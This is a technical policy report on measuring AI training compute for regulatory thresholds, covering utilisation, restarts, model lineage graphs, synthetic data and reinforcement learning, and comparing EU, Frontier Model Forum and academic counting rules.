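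H and U also have to refer to the same peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average of 558 TFLOP/s per H100. It calculates that this is 56% of the theoretical peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, the highest rate that matrix multiplications reach in practice according to an engineering handbook. Multiplying 70% by 989 would overstate the compute by about a quarter.

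Asking for the measured rate is safer because it replaces both H and U, so the calculation needs no assumption about the peak. *Deep Ignorance* reports about 15,632 GPU-hours for training from start to finish. At a measured rate of 558 TFLOP/s per GPU, that is 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Recomputed activations

During the backward pass, a training program needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and recalculate them when needed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this extra work from training compute. The Forum excludes it because recalculating activations saves memory without making the model more capable.

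A properly calculated MFU already excludes recomputation, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains, but a hardware counter that measures all the arithmetic on a chip would include it. A program that recalculates every activation runs the forward pass twice and performs about eight operations per parameter and token, while the formula counts six. An estimate based on the counter would then be a third too high. The Commission defines its margin as a share of the reported figure, and by that measure the error is 25%, which would leave little room for any other mistake.

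Developers can say whether they used this technique and at which stages. Meta did not use it when training Llama 3.1 405B on texts of about 8,000 tokens, which Erben and colleagues say made up roughly 95% of the training.

### Shared chips and restarts

Some clusters let several processes use one chip at the same time. The scheduler may then record the same chip-hour under two jobs, and the monitoring tools don't show how much of the work belonged to each. Erben and colleagues describe a chip that trains one model in a 16-bit format while it runs another in FP8. They recommend calculating all the work at the chip's peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't hide a large run. They expect such sharing to be rare in frontier training because large models need most of a chip's memory.

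Restarts are much more common, and they affect both L and U. L should be the time when jobs held their chips, which can be shorter than the calendar time. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a new cluster with frequent hardware faults. After each interruption, the team had to submit another job, and once the cluster had opened to other users, that job waited until enough machines were free. Job records exclude this waiting time from the GPU-hours because no chips are allocated yet. Multiplying the number of chips by the days between the first start and the last finish would include it.

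Lost time within a job is harder to remove. After a failure, thousands of chips may sit idle while the program loads the latest checkpoint, and the program then repeats the steps completed since that checkpoint. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures reduced MFU by only 1%, which would mean less than two minutes lost per interruption. Meta said effective training time was above 90%, which would allow up to 17 minutes.

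Neither figure would move Llama across a legal threshold. The effect is larger for Beam, where using the normal MFU of 21% for every step would overstate the compute by a sixth. An auditor should check whether a reported MFU covers all the logged hours or only the periods when training ran smoothly.

The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention training steps that a program had to repeat after a failure. The updates lost in the failure never reached the final weights, so there is a reasonable case for leaving them out, and the Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model for a similar reason. The formula based on parameters and tokens leaves them out if the company counts only the tokens that led to the final weights, but the hardware-based total includes them unless someone subtracts them.

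### Which method to use

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. They argue that it is simple, works for any training technique and lets companies keep their model designs and datasets confidential. The method is less helpful when the law excludes particular activities, because a total for a group of chips doesn't show how many operations each technique used. It also misses computation on hardware the company doesn't control, such as running a model through another company's online service.

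The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. It describes the hardware-based method as chip-days multiplied by peak performance, which ignores utilisation and so gives an upper limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Forum suggests using such rough methods to decide which models need a closer calculation. An upper limit is well suited to that purpose but would be misleading as a final figure.

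The confidentiality argument for the hardware-based method is weaker than it looks. A company normally calculates MFU from the number of parameters and the tokens processed per second, so a regulator checking the MFU needs much of the information the method was supposed to protect.

Multiplying MFU by the number of chips, the time and the peak rate reverses the calculation that produced the MFU, so the result is close to 6 × parameters × tokens. A match between the two estimates therefore shows only that the company's hours, speeds and token counts are consistent with each other, not that any of them is true. Comparing the estimates can still reveal an omission, for example if the logged hours are too few for the number of tokens. Energy use could provide a third estimate that doesn't rely on token counts.

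The two methods' estimates can differ by more than the Commission's margin. Erben and colleagues compare 23 models whose developers disclosed the necessary details and find an average difference of about 1.4 times, with considerable variation. They cite earlier research in which the two methods usually agreed, and differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. A company has better information than outside researchers, so a twofold gap in its own figures would need an explanation.

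Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates and use their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. For Llama 3.1 405B, the harmonic mean of 4.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 is 4.1 × 10^25, which seems reasonable. But if the company had entered 98% for U, the harmonic mean would be about 5.6 × 10^25, which neither method supports when applied correctly. It would be better to find the cause of a large gap before averaging.

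### Totals for very large clusters

Erben and colleagues think it would be unwieldy for regulators to request every chip's log for the largest runs. They expect a run on 100,000 GPUs to have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, or more than 4,000 in ninety days. They suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of GPUs in use, the average utilisation and the total running time.

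These averages can give the wrong answer if the number of chips and the utilisation changed together. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips at 40% MFU for 30 days and then on 2,000 chips at 10% MFU for another 30 days. The simple averages are 6,000 chips and 25% MFU. Multiplying them by 60 days gives a total that is 29% too low, because the 25% average weights both periods equally even though the first used five times as many chips.

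Reporting GPU-hours and MFU separately for each period avoids the problem and follows the Commission's instruction to add up the periods. The report would still be short, with perhaps one line for each change in the number of chips or the training set-up. If the company keeps the detailed logs, an auditor can choose a few of those lines and recalculate them from the job records and step times.

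## Joining many jobs and shared checkpoints into one model's total

Applying the formulas for training compute requires knowing which jobs belong to the model, and identifying those jobs can be harder than the arithmetic. A training run, meaning all the jobs that together produce one set of weights, may span hundreds of job records, several clusters and more than a year, and the scheduler has no entry that links the records.

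Hardware failures cause many of the separate job records. A company may also start a run on one cluster and finish it on a newer one. The second cluster has its own scheduler, so the job numbers don't connect the two halves of the run.

Training can also go wrong while the hardware is working. Sometimes the model's error suddenly climbs, and the engineers return to a checkpoint from before the climb, perhaps skip some data, and continue. After such a rollback, the log shows two jobs that cover the same stretch of training, and only one of them led to the final weights.

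Most large models now go through several stages of training, and developers often build several products from one base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built its Olmo 3 family of open models. The base model went through pre-training, more training on selected data, an extension to longer texts, and fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The developers then made two products from it, a reasoning model called Think and an instruction-following model called Instruct, each with further training of its own.

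For the larger, 32-billion-parameter size, the shared base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours. Think's own training added 97,000 and Instruct's only 7,000. A search of the log for jobs named after Instruct would therefore find 0.6% of the GPU-hours behind it. Adding the full totals of both products would count the shared base twice, giving 2.35 million GPU-hours for work that took 1.22 million.

Instruct, like Think, builds on the fine-tuning on reasoning examples, because the developers had found that it improved Instruct's mathematics and programming. An auditor going by the models' names would probably assign that fine-tuning to Think alone.

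### Tracing back from the released weights

An auditor can avoid these errors by drawing the model's lineage as a graph. Each checkpoint is a node, and each job is a link from the checkpoint it loaded to the checkpoint it wrote. A job that starts from random weights has no checkpoint behind it, and a job that merges models has two or more. The auditor then works backwards:

1. Identify the file of released weights, preferably by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do.
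2. Find the job that wrote the file, and the checkpoint or checkpoints which that job loaded.
3. Repeat this for each of those checkpoints until every path ends at random weights or at a model from outside the company.
4. List all the jobs found on the way, remove duplicates, and add up their compute.

In symbols, the total for a model M is

C(M) = Σ c(j), for every job j in J(M)

where c(j) is the compute of one job and J(M) is the set of jobs from which some path leads to M. A set contains each member only once, so a job counts once however many paths run through it.

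Working backwards also automatically leaves out jobs that aren't on a path to the released model. An evaluation job loads a checkpoint but writes no new weights, and a job that trains an abandoned version of the model writes weights that no later job loads.

Accounting for rollbacks requires more detail than the scheduler records. Suppose a job saved checkpoints after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the next job loaded the one from step 20,000. The last third of the first job's training was discarded, but the scheduler has a single record for the whole job. The auditor has to split the job at its checkpoints, and usually only the training program's own log shows when the job reached each step. Two weeks of discarded training in a ninety-day run account for about 16% of its GPU-hours.

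### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a base model with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, moving to a new cluster partway through. One team then specialises the model for programming and another for mathematics. The company averages the two sets of weights and releases the result.

| Jobs | Checkpoint loaded | Checkpoint written | Compute (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, old cluster | None | base-1 | 1.8 |
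| Pre-training, new cluster | base-1 | base-2 | 1.2 |
| Programming | base-2 | code | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | base-2 | maths | 0.5 |
| Merge | code and maths | release | Close to 0 |

The auditor traces the release back to the merge, then to the two specialised versions, and then to base-2, which both versions loaded. Base-2 appears on two paths, but the auditor counts the jobs that produced it only once. The total is (3.0 + 0.4 + 0.5) × 10^25 = 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

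One likely mistake is to ask each team for its model's total and add the answers. The programming team would correctly answer 3.4 × 10^25 and the mathematics team 3.5 × 10^25, but the sum, 6.9 × 10^25, counts the base model twice. The correct total is 3.9 × 10^25. The error doesn't change the legal result here, because both figures lie between the European threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. It would change the result if the company had merged four versions that each added 0.4 × 10^25 to the base model. The correct total would then be 4.6 × 10^25, but the four teams' answers would add up to 13.6 × 10^25, which is above California's threshold.

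The opposite mistake, undercounting, is more dangerous for a regulator. If the company pre-trained the base model more than a year ago and its main database keeps only recent jobs, an export will contain just the two specialisations. They add up to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The total would be too low by a factor of more than four, even though every record in the export would be accurate.

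### What should count

The graph shows which jobs are ancestors of a model, but people disagree about whether only ancestors should count toward the model's compute total. A company also spends compute on experiments, on versions it abandons, and on "teacher" models whose outputs it uses to train a smaller or newer model (distillation).

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. They needn't count compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments in data generation. They can also leave out evaluations and the training of teacher models and auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. When a provider merges weights or starts from existing ones,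 it must include the compute that produced them.

The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions and branches from a model's total because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum counts everything as one model. This wording doesn't clearly cover the example above, where the company only averaged the weights. The Forum also suggests that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a six-month period, since assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information.

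Erben and colleagues count computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training inputs specific to that model. They leave out discarded branches, which they compare to prior research that benefits every new model. When specialised versions are merged, they recommend counting the shared base once and adding each version's own training, which gives 3.9 × 10^25 in the example. If a teacher doesn't change during the student's training, they would count at most the compute it uses to produce outputs.

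Erben and colleagues make an exception that seems hard to defend. If a company combines ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each into one larger model, they suggest counting only the largest of the ten, because combining models may not create new abilities. The total would be 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the European threshold. The Commission's rule on existing weights would give 10^26 FLOP if the ten models had no common base. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use the exception to hide compute, but know of no evidence that this would become common.

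Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the whole project, including teacher models, evaluations and abandoned branches. They argue that a narrow rule gives developers an incentive to move work into whatever it exempts, and that the Forum's guidelines would let developers omit a substantial part of development. They also note that developers sometimes train several models and release the one that performs best. Training the rejected models was part of finding the released one, even though it does not descend from them.

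Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to make open models or datasets that a developer got from others for free, partly because the amount is often impossible to find out. To stop a company from publishing its own base model and then treating it as free, regulators could still count anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Work done only to reduce risks to society would also be exempt, if the developer justified this in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

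| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches | Not named, but probably excluded as lessons learnt | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Exploratory experiments | Exclude | Exclude if discarded versions of the model | Exclude | Count |
| Rolled-back steps | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named, but the principle covers them |
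| Training a teacher model | Exclude | Not named | Exclude, unless teacher and student train together | Count, unless the teacher is a free open model |
| Weights that go into a merger | Count | Count if further training follows | Count a shared base once, plus each version's own training | Count |

The strongest argument for a wider count is that a company may train several models to find the best one. Suppose it trains ten candidates from one base, each with 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases the best. The released model's lineage includes only 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP from this stage, but the company used 3.0 × 10^25. The Commission's treatment of generated data suggests that the larger figure may be right. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the guidelines count all 100, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. The same reasoning seems to apply to the ten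 candidate models.

The case for counting ordinary experiments toward a model's total is weaker. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, and wasteful experiments add compute without making the model more capable. An experiment may also inform several later models, and Casper and colleagues don't say how to divide its compute among them. They accept that some ambiguity about basic research is inevitable.

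A whole-project total would be easier to calculate in one respect, because an auditor could add up every job charged to the project without working out which branch led to the release. The total's reliability would then depend on whether jobs were charged to the correct budget codes.

Regulating families of models rather than single models would make some of these questions less important. Casper and colleagues mention this option for closely related models, and the Commission partly adopts it by treating everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, both before and after release. Providers also have to keep monitoring the total compute. A model released at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the European threshold if the company later added 0.2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. But the guidelines' annex on training compute doesn't specify whether to add together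 the compute of two versions that the company never merges.

### DeepSeek-V3

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, to show what a narrow count can miss. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues say that this figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that served as V3's teacher, and that DeepSeek did not publish R1's development costs. They conclude that V3 actually cost much more.

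At two dollars per GPU-hour, $6 million pays for three million GPU-hours, or about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the rate used in the earlier examples. The Commission's rules would exclude the teacher's training, so V3 would stay below the European threshold unless other counted work, such as generating its training data, added a great deal of compute. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues' principles would include it, and V3 would then pass the threshold if the teacher's training and all other omitted work came to more than 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

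The case also shows why a wide count still needs a lineage graph. DeepSeek trained the published version of R1 from V3's base weights, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the base model twice, as in the invented merger. R1 adds only the compute DeepSeek used on it after the two models separated. This makes R1, the teacher, a weaker example of hidden compute than it first appears, although the $6 million would still leave out the failed experiments and abandoned versions behind both models.

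### How much development surrounds the final run

Published figures from a few developers and researchers show how much a whole-project rule would add. The most detailed come from the Allen Institute. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs used 1.49 million, or 17.8%. Experiments, failed runs and other development used the rest. The researchers separately report another 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate training data, because that work ran on a different kind of chip whose GPU-hours aren't comparable.

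Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pre-training and more than 91% in each later stage. The later stages have small final runs, but each has its own settings and data to test. Morrison and colleagues expect development's overall share to increase as companies add more stages.

The institute's earlier models used a smaller share of their compute for development. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists 813 development runs that used 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, which leaves about 59% for the final runs. It puts the environmental impact of development at about half that of training, or a third of the two combined. The Olmo 3 paper restates this as development taking about half of total compute, so development's share has risen more steeply since then than that paper suggests.

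*BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an open model with 176 billion parameters, reports that the final training run produced about 37% of the project's carbon emissions and that other work, such as intermediate runs and evaluations, produced the rest.

For commercial developers, the evidence is about spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Using stock market filings, they got 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

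| Project or company | What the figure measures | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | GPU-hours | 59% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, without data generation | 17.8% |
| BLOOM | Carbon emissions | 37% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Compute spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | Compute spending | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Compute spending | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. Epoch AI, the research institute that published it, started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It then had to assume how OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over time. For GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The run would cost $130 million using all the low values and $1.2 billion using all the high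 ones.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's other work reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% share of spending would be about 18% of FLOP. A company's total also includes research for models it hasn't released yet, so none of the three commercial ratios describes a particular model.

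Even as rough guides, the ratios show that a threshold designed for one way of counting wouldn't work for another. The invented model has a lineage total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If its final runs were 59% of the project's compute, as with the earlier OLMo models, the project total would be 6.6 × 10^25. With Olmo 3's share, it would be 2.2 × 10^26, more than twice California's threshold. A legislature that adopted the principle of Casper and colleagues without raising its threshold would regulate much smaller models than it does now.

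### When nobody recorded the checkpoint

All of this assumes the auditor can find out which checkpoint each job loaded. In Slurm, the job's script may be the only record of that. If the company didn't keep the script or log the job's settings in an experiment tracker, the auditor may have only an engineer's memory to rely on.

Even a saved script may not show which checkpoint a job started from. Scripts often tell the program to load a file called "latest", which refers to a different checkpoint every few hours. Engineers copy checkpoints to another cluster under new names, and storage clean-ups delete the intermediate ones. An auditor might then have the record and script for every job and still not know whether the mathematics team started from base-2 or another model.

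If a model's logged jobs processed too few tokens for its size and performance, the list is probably missing an ancestor. An auditor with access to two models' weights can also compare them to find a common base, since fine-tuning tends to change weights only slightly. It is much easier for the training program to record the hash of every checkpoint it loads and saves, together with the job number, while the job is running.

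Current proposals don't clearly require providers to record which checkpoint each job started from. Erben and colleagues suspect that companies' internal compute estimates are less formally documented and harder to trace than regulation would need. Yet the records they would ask providers to keep cover clusters, utilisation, training time, model design and the estimation method, with no mention of starting checkpoints. The Commission asks for a total to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. A provider could supply both without listing the checkpoints the model was built from, and an official who received 0.9 × 10^25 for the merged model couldn't tell from the notification that the base model's compute was missing.

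## Counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A lineage graph links jobs through the checkpoints they load and save, so it can miss the jobs that produced a model's training data. Generating text with one model to train another is inference, which changes no weights but can use a lot of chip time. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used more than three times as many GPU-hours to generate data as it did for the final runs, although on a different kind of chip.

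### Data generated on a shared service

If a team generates synthetic data in its own job, the scheduler records the chips and hours. But the team may find it easier to send its requests to a service that already runs the model for customers and staff. Suppose the service holds 5,000 GPUs for 30 days, which the job record shows as 3.6 million GPU-hours. The data team might account for a third of the work, mostly at night when customers send fewer requests, but the job record would be the same if the team had sent none.

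The inference gateway's log is more useful here, because an auditor can add up the tokens logged under the team's API key, a code that identifies who sent a request. But the gateway doesn't record what happens to the text afterwards. Someone may have filtered it, mixed it with other data and renamed the result before a training job read it months later. By then, the company may have deleted the gateway log.

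### What the EU rule covers

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards cumulative training compute. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to the forward passes used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. They exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, run failed experiments or train teacher models.

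This rule applies to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For that test, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law.

The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is unclear. Suppose a company generates ten batches of data with different prompts and trains on the best one. It could call the other nine batches discarded samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't. The Commission reasons that a provider needs the rejected samples to find the good ones, so all ten batches should count if the company generated them to compare them. If it abandoned one method and later tried another, the first attempt looks more like a failed experiment. An auditor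 would need to know how the company chose its data, and job records don't show that.

The exemption for public data is practical, because synthetic text on the internet may be indistinguishable from other text. But the guidelines don't specify when the data has to become public, so a company could generate a large dataset, train on it, publish it and then leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. The rule that Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's own recent releases would help close this gap.

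### Calculating the cost of generation

Generating text requires only forward passes, so the formula has a two where the training formula has a six:

C ≈ 2 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model that generates the data, and D is the number of tokens it processes. If a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) has 400 billion parameters and generates 10 trillion tokens, the cost is

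2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the synthetic data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 80% of the European threshold, before any training on the data begins. If the company kept only the best tenth of the data and counted only the compute used to generate that tenth, it would report 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose it then trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them from the synthetic data it kept. The training formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

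| What the company counts | Generation (10^24 FLOP) | Training (10^24 FLOP) | Total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated samples | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Only the samples it kept | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| No generation | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Only the first total exceeds the threshold, and it is the one that follows the Commission's rule.

D should include prompt tokens, since the model processes them too. If each 500-token answer needs a 2,000-token prompt, counting only the answers would give a fifth of the true figure. If the serving software saves its calculations for a prompt and reuses them for many answers, the prompt counts once. As in the training formula, only active parameters count, so a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters would generate the same 10 trillion tokens for 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

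In some forms of distillation, the teacher processes the student's training data and gives a probability for each possible next token, rather than generating text. By the same formula, if the 400-billion-parameter model did this for 10 trillion tokens, its forward passes would again use 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on those tokens would take 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The exemption for teacher models covers only their training, so the Commission's general rule seems to include these forward passes. If so, a small model could come close to the threshold almost entirely because of its teacher's forward passes.

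An auditor who has GPU-hours but no token counts needs a different utilisation figure for generation than for training, because chips that generate text spend much of their time moving data through memory. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed an MFU of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference, and 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. At 10%, the 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would take about 22 million H100 GPU-hours. If the auditor applied the 40% that Llama 3.1 405B reached in pre-training to those hours, the compute estimate would be four times too high. Token counts from the gateway avoid this problem.

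### The case against counting reusable data

Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the total because it isn't specific to one model. A company could store a file of synthetic textbooks for years and then use it to train a different model. They compare generating such a file to preparing an ordinary dataset.

They also give practical reasons against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. One company may keep one generated answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so the same finished dataset can take very different amounts of compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Counting generation could also treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys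 it.

The first argument is the weakest, because compute spent on reusable data can still make a model more capable. A base model's weights are reusable too, and Erben and colleagues count the compute behind a shared base. The difficulty of tracing data is a better objection, but it applies mainly to data from outside the company, since a company can log what its own models generate. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting the compute they leave out. A company that followed their rule in Europe would risk reporting too little.

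They do count data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible future positions to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. The moves had little value for training any other model, because they came from that version of the program.

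### Reinforcement learning step by step

Reinforcement learning for language models also trains a model on its own attempts. The process repeats three steps, often thousands of times:

1. **Generate attempts.** Inference servers load the current weights and write several answers to each problem. Their logs may show the number of tokens. The scheduler may record the servers as part of the training job or as a separate service.
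2. **Score the attempts.** For a programming problem, another system may run the model's code against a set of tests. Its logs show which tests passed, but the work often runs on ordinary processors and may be missing from GPU accounts. For other problems, a reward model may read the answers on its own GPUs, with its own service log.
3. **Update the weights.** The training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and sends the new weights to the inference servers. An experiment tracker usually records the step number, the average score and the number of tokens in the update.

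The servers may receive new weights after every update without anyone saving a checkpoint. Their logs then need to identify the weights by run and step number, since there is no saved file to refer to.

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 16,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each in one cycle, for a total of 160 million tokens. A reward model with 100 billion parameters processes every attempt, and the training program uses all of them.

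| Step | Calculation | FLOP per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 2 × 400 billion × 160 million | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Score | 2 × 100 billion × 160 million | 0.3 × 10^20 |
| Update | 6 × 400 billion × 160 million | 3.8 × 10^20 |

Ten thousand cycles would take about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the European threshold. If the program trained on only a tenth of the attempts, the updates would take a tenth as much compute, and generation would account for the largest share.

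Each step's share of GPU-hours can differ from its share of operations. The updates perform three times as many operations as generation, but the two steps take equal chip time if generation runs at 10% MFU and the updates at 30%. An auditor who applied one utilisation figure to the whole job could badly misestimate the operation count.

The Commission's guidelines don't discuss these steps separately. The attempts are synthetic data that outsiders can't access, so the rule on generation appears to cover them, including attempts the program doesn't train on. The exemption for training a reward model doesn't mention the compute used to run the reward model. The general rule suggests counting that compute, and Erben and colleagues would count it when the scores depend on the model in training. California's definition mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that includes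 the attempts or only the updates.

### How large a share reinforcement learning takes

Post-training, the training that follows pre-training, used to need little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute went to post-training, much of it to improve reasoning. That figure covers all post-training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone may be lower.

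Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, appears to have a higher share. According to Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model, which would put the share above half of the two combined. The post also claims that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at frontier laboratories in general. It cites DeepSeek-R1 as part of the same shift, but that model's share of about 20% is poor support for the claim.

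Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise describe laboratories as focused on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. This compute seems clearly to be growing, but there isn't enough public information to say what share of the total it typically makes up. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

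Even a 20% share could determine a model's legal status, because it would put any model with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training over the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues would nevertheless let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together used less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They argue that estimation errors are about that large anyway. But omitting techniques always lowers the total, while estimation errors can also raise it. For a model close to the threshold, it would be safer to include at least a rough figure for them.

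### Data bought from another company

A company can buy synthetic data by sending requests over the internet to another developer's model through an API. The buyer's job records don't show the generation, because it ran on the seller's chips. Read literally, the Commission's rule still requires the buyer to count the seller's forward passes, because the rule doesn't depend on who generated the data.

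A buyer knows from its bill how many tokens it paid for but usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, so it can only calculate a range for the compute used. If it bought 500 billion tokens and the model has between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters, generation took between 5 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the higher figure is small compared with the European threshold, so the uncertainty would rarely matter. For 10 trillion tokens, the range would be 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and the buyer would need a better estimate.

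Public documents can help an auditor find such purchases. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* asks providers to describe synthetic data made by them or on their behalf, including by third parties. They must name the model that generated the data if that model is on the market. But they report the size of their training data only as one of three broad ranges for each type of content, with all sources combined. For text, the highest range is anything above 10 trillion tokens. The summary can therefore reveal that a company trained on another model's outputs without showing how many it used.

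### Customer conversations

A company may also train on its model's conversations with customers. The model's replies are synthetic data and are usually not public. The Commission's guidelines don't say whether the compute that produced them counts. Recital 111 refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", but the company generated these replies to serve customers. On the other hand, it would have needed the same compute to generate similar text specially for training.

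Counting discarded data would produce strange results here. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model processes 100 trillion tokens for customers and the company trains on 1% of them. Generating the selected conversations takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while generating all the conversations takes 8 × 10^25. The Commission's reason for counting rejected samples doesn't apply well, because the company would have served the other customers anyway. Counting only the selected conversations seems a reasonable compromise, though the guidelines don't provide for it.

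In the Commission's template, providers state whether they trained on user interactions with their models, but an auditor can't tell from a yes or no how many tokens came from those interactions.

### One dataset for several models

If a company trains three models on the same synthetic dataset, the guidelines don't specify how to count the compute used to generate it. If generating the data took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, dividing that equally would add about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to each model's total. Each share would fall whenever the company trained another model on the data, even though the earlier models would be no less capable.

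Counting the full compute used to generate the dataset toward each model makes more sense, since each model benefits from the whole dataset. This also matches how the Commission treats existing weights. Anyone adding up the company's compute across models should count that compute only once, as with a shared base model.

### Tagging data when a model generates it

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if the gateway tagged each request. For internal requests, the tag could contain a dataset number and the hash of the model's checkpoint, and the gateway could add the token count automatically. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log with a field for whether inference feeds into training.

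| Case | Useful tag | What the tag can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data generated on a shared service | Dataset number, checkpoint hash, token count | Whether a model later trained on the data |
| Reinforcement learning | Run number, step number, token count | Whether the law counts the scoring |
| Data bought through an API | Order number, model name, token count | The size of the seller's model |
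| Customer conversations | Request number, checkpoint hash, token count | Whether the company will later train on them |
| One dataset for several models | Dataset number | Which models used it, and how to divide the cost |

Customer conversations are the hardest case for tagging because the company may decide to train on them months later. If it does, it needs a second record listing the request numbers that went into the dataset. The training job should then record the dataset number, just as it records its starting checkpoint. This second record would also show which models shared a dataset. If another model paraphrases the text first, the new version has to keep the original request numbers so that it can still be traced to the conversations.

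For purchased data, the seller could supply the missing compute figure. But a buyer who knew the FLOP count and the number of tokens could calculate the model's number of active parameters by dividing the FLOP count by twice the number of tokens. A seller that wants to keep its model's size secret would have to send the compute figure directly to the regulator.

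## Tracking models used inside the company

The gateway tags that help trace synthetic data can also show which models a company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal "helpful-only" versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or start training runs.

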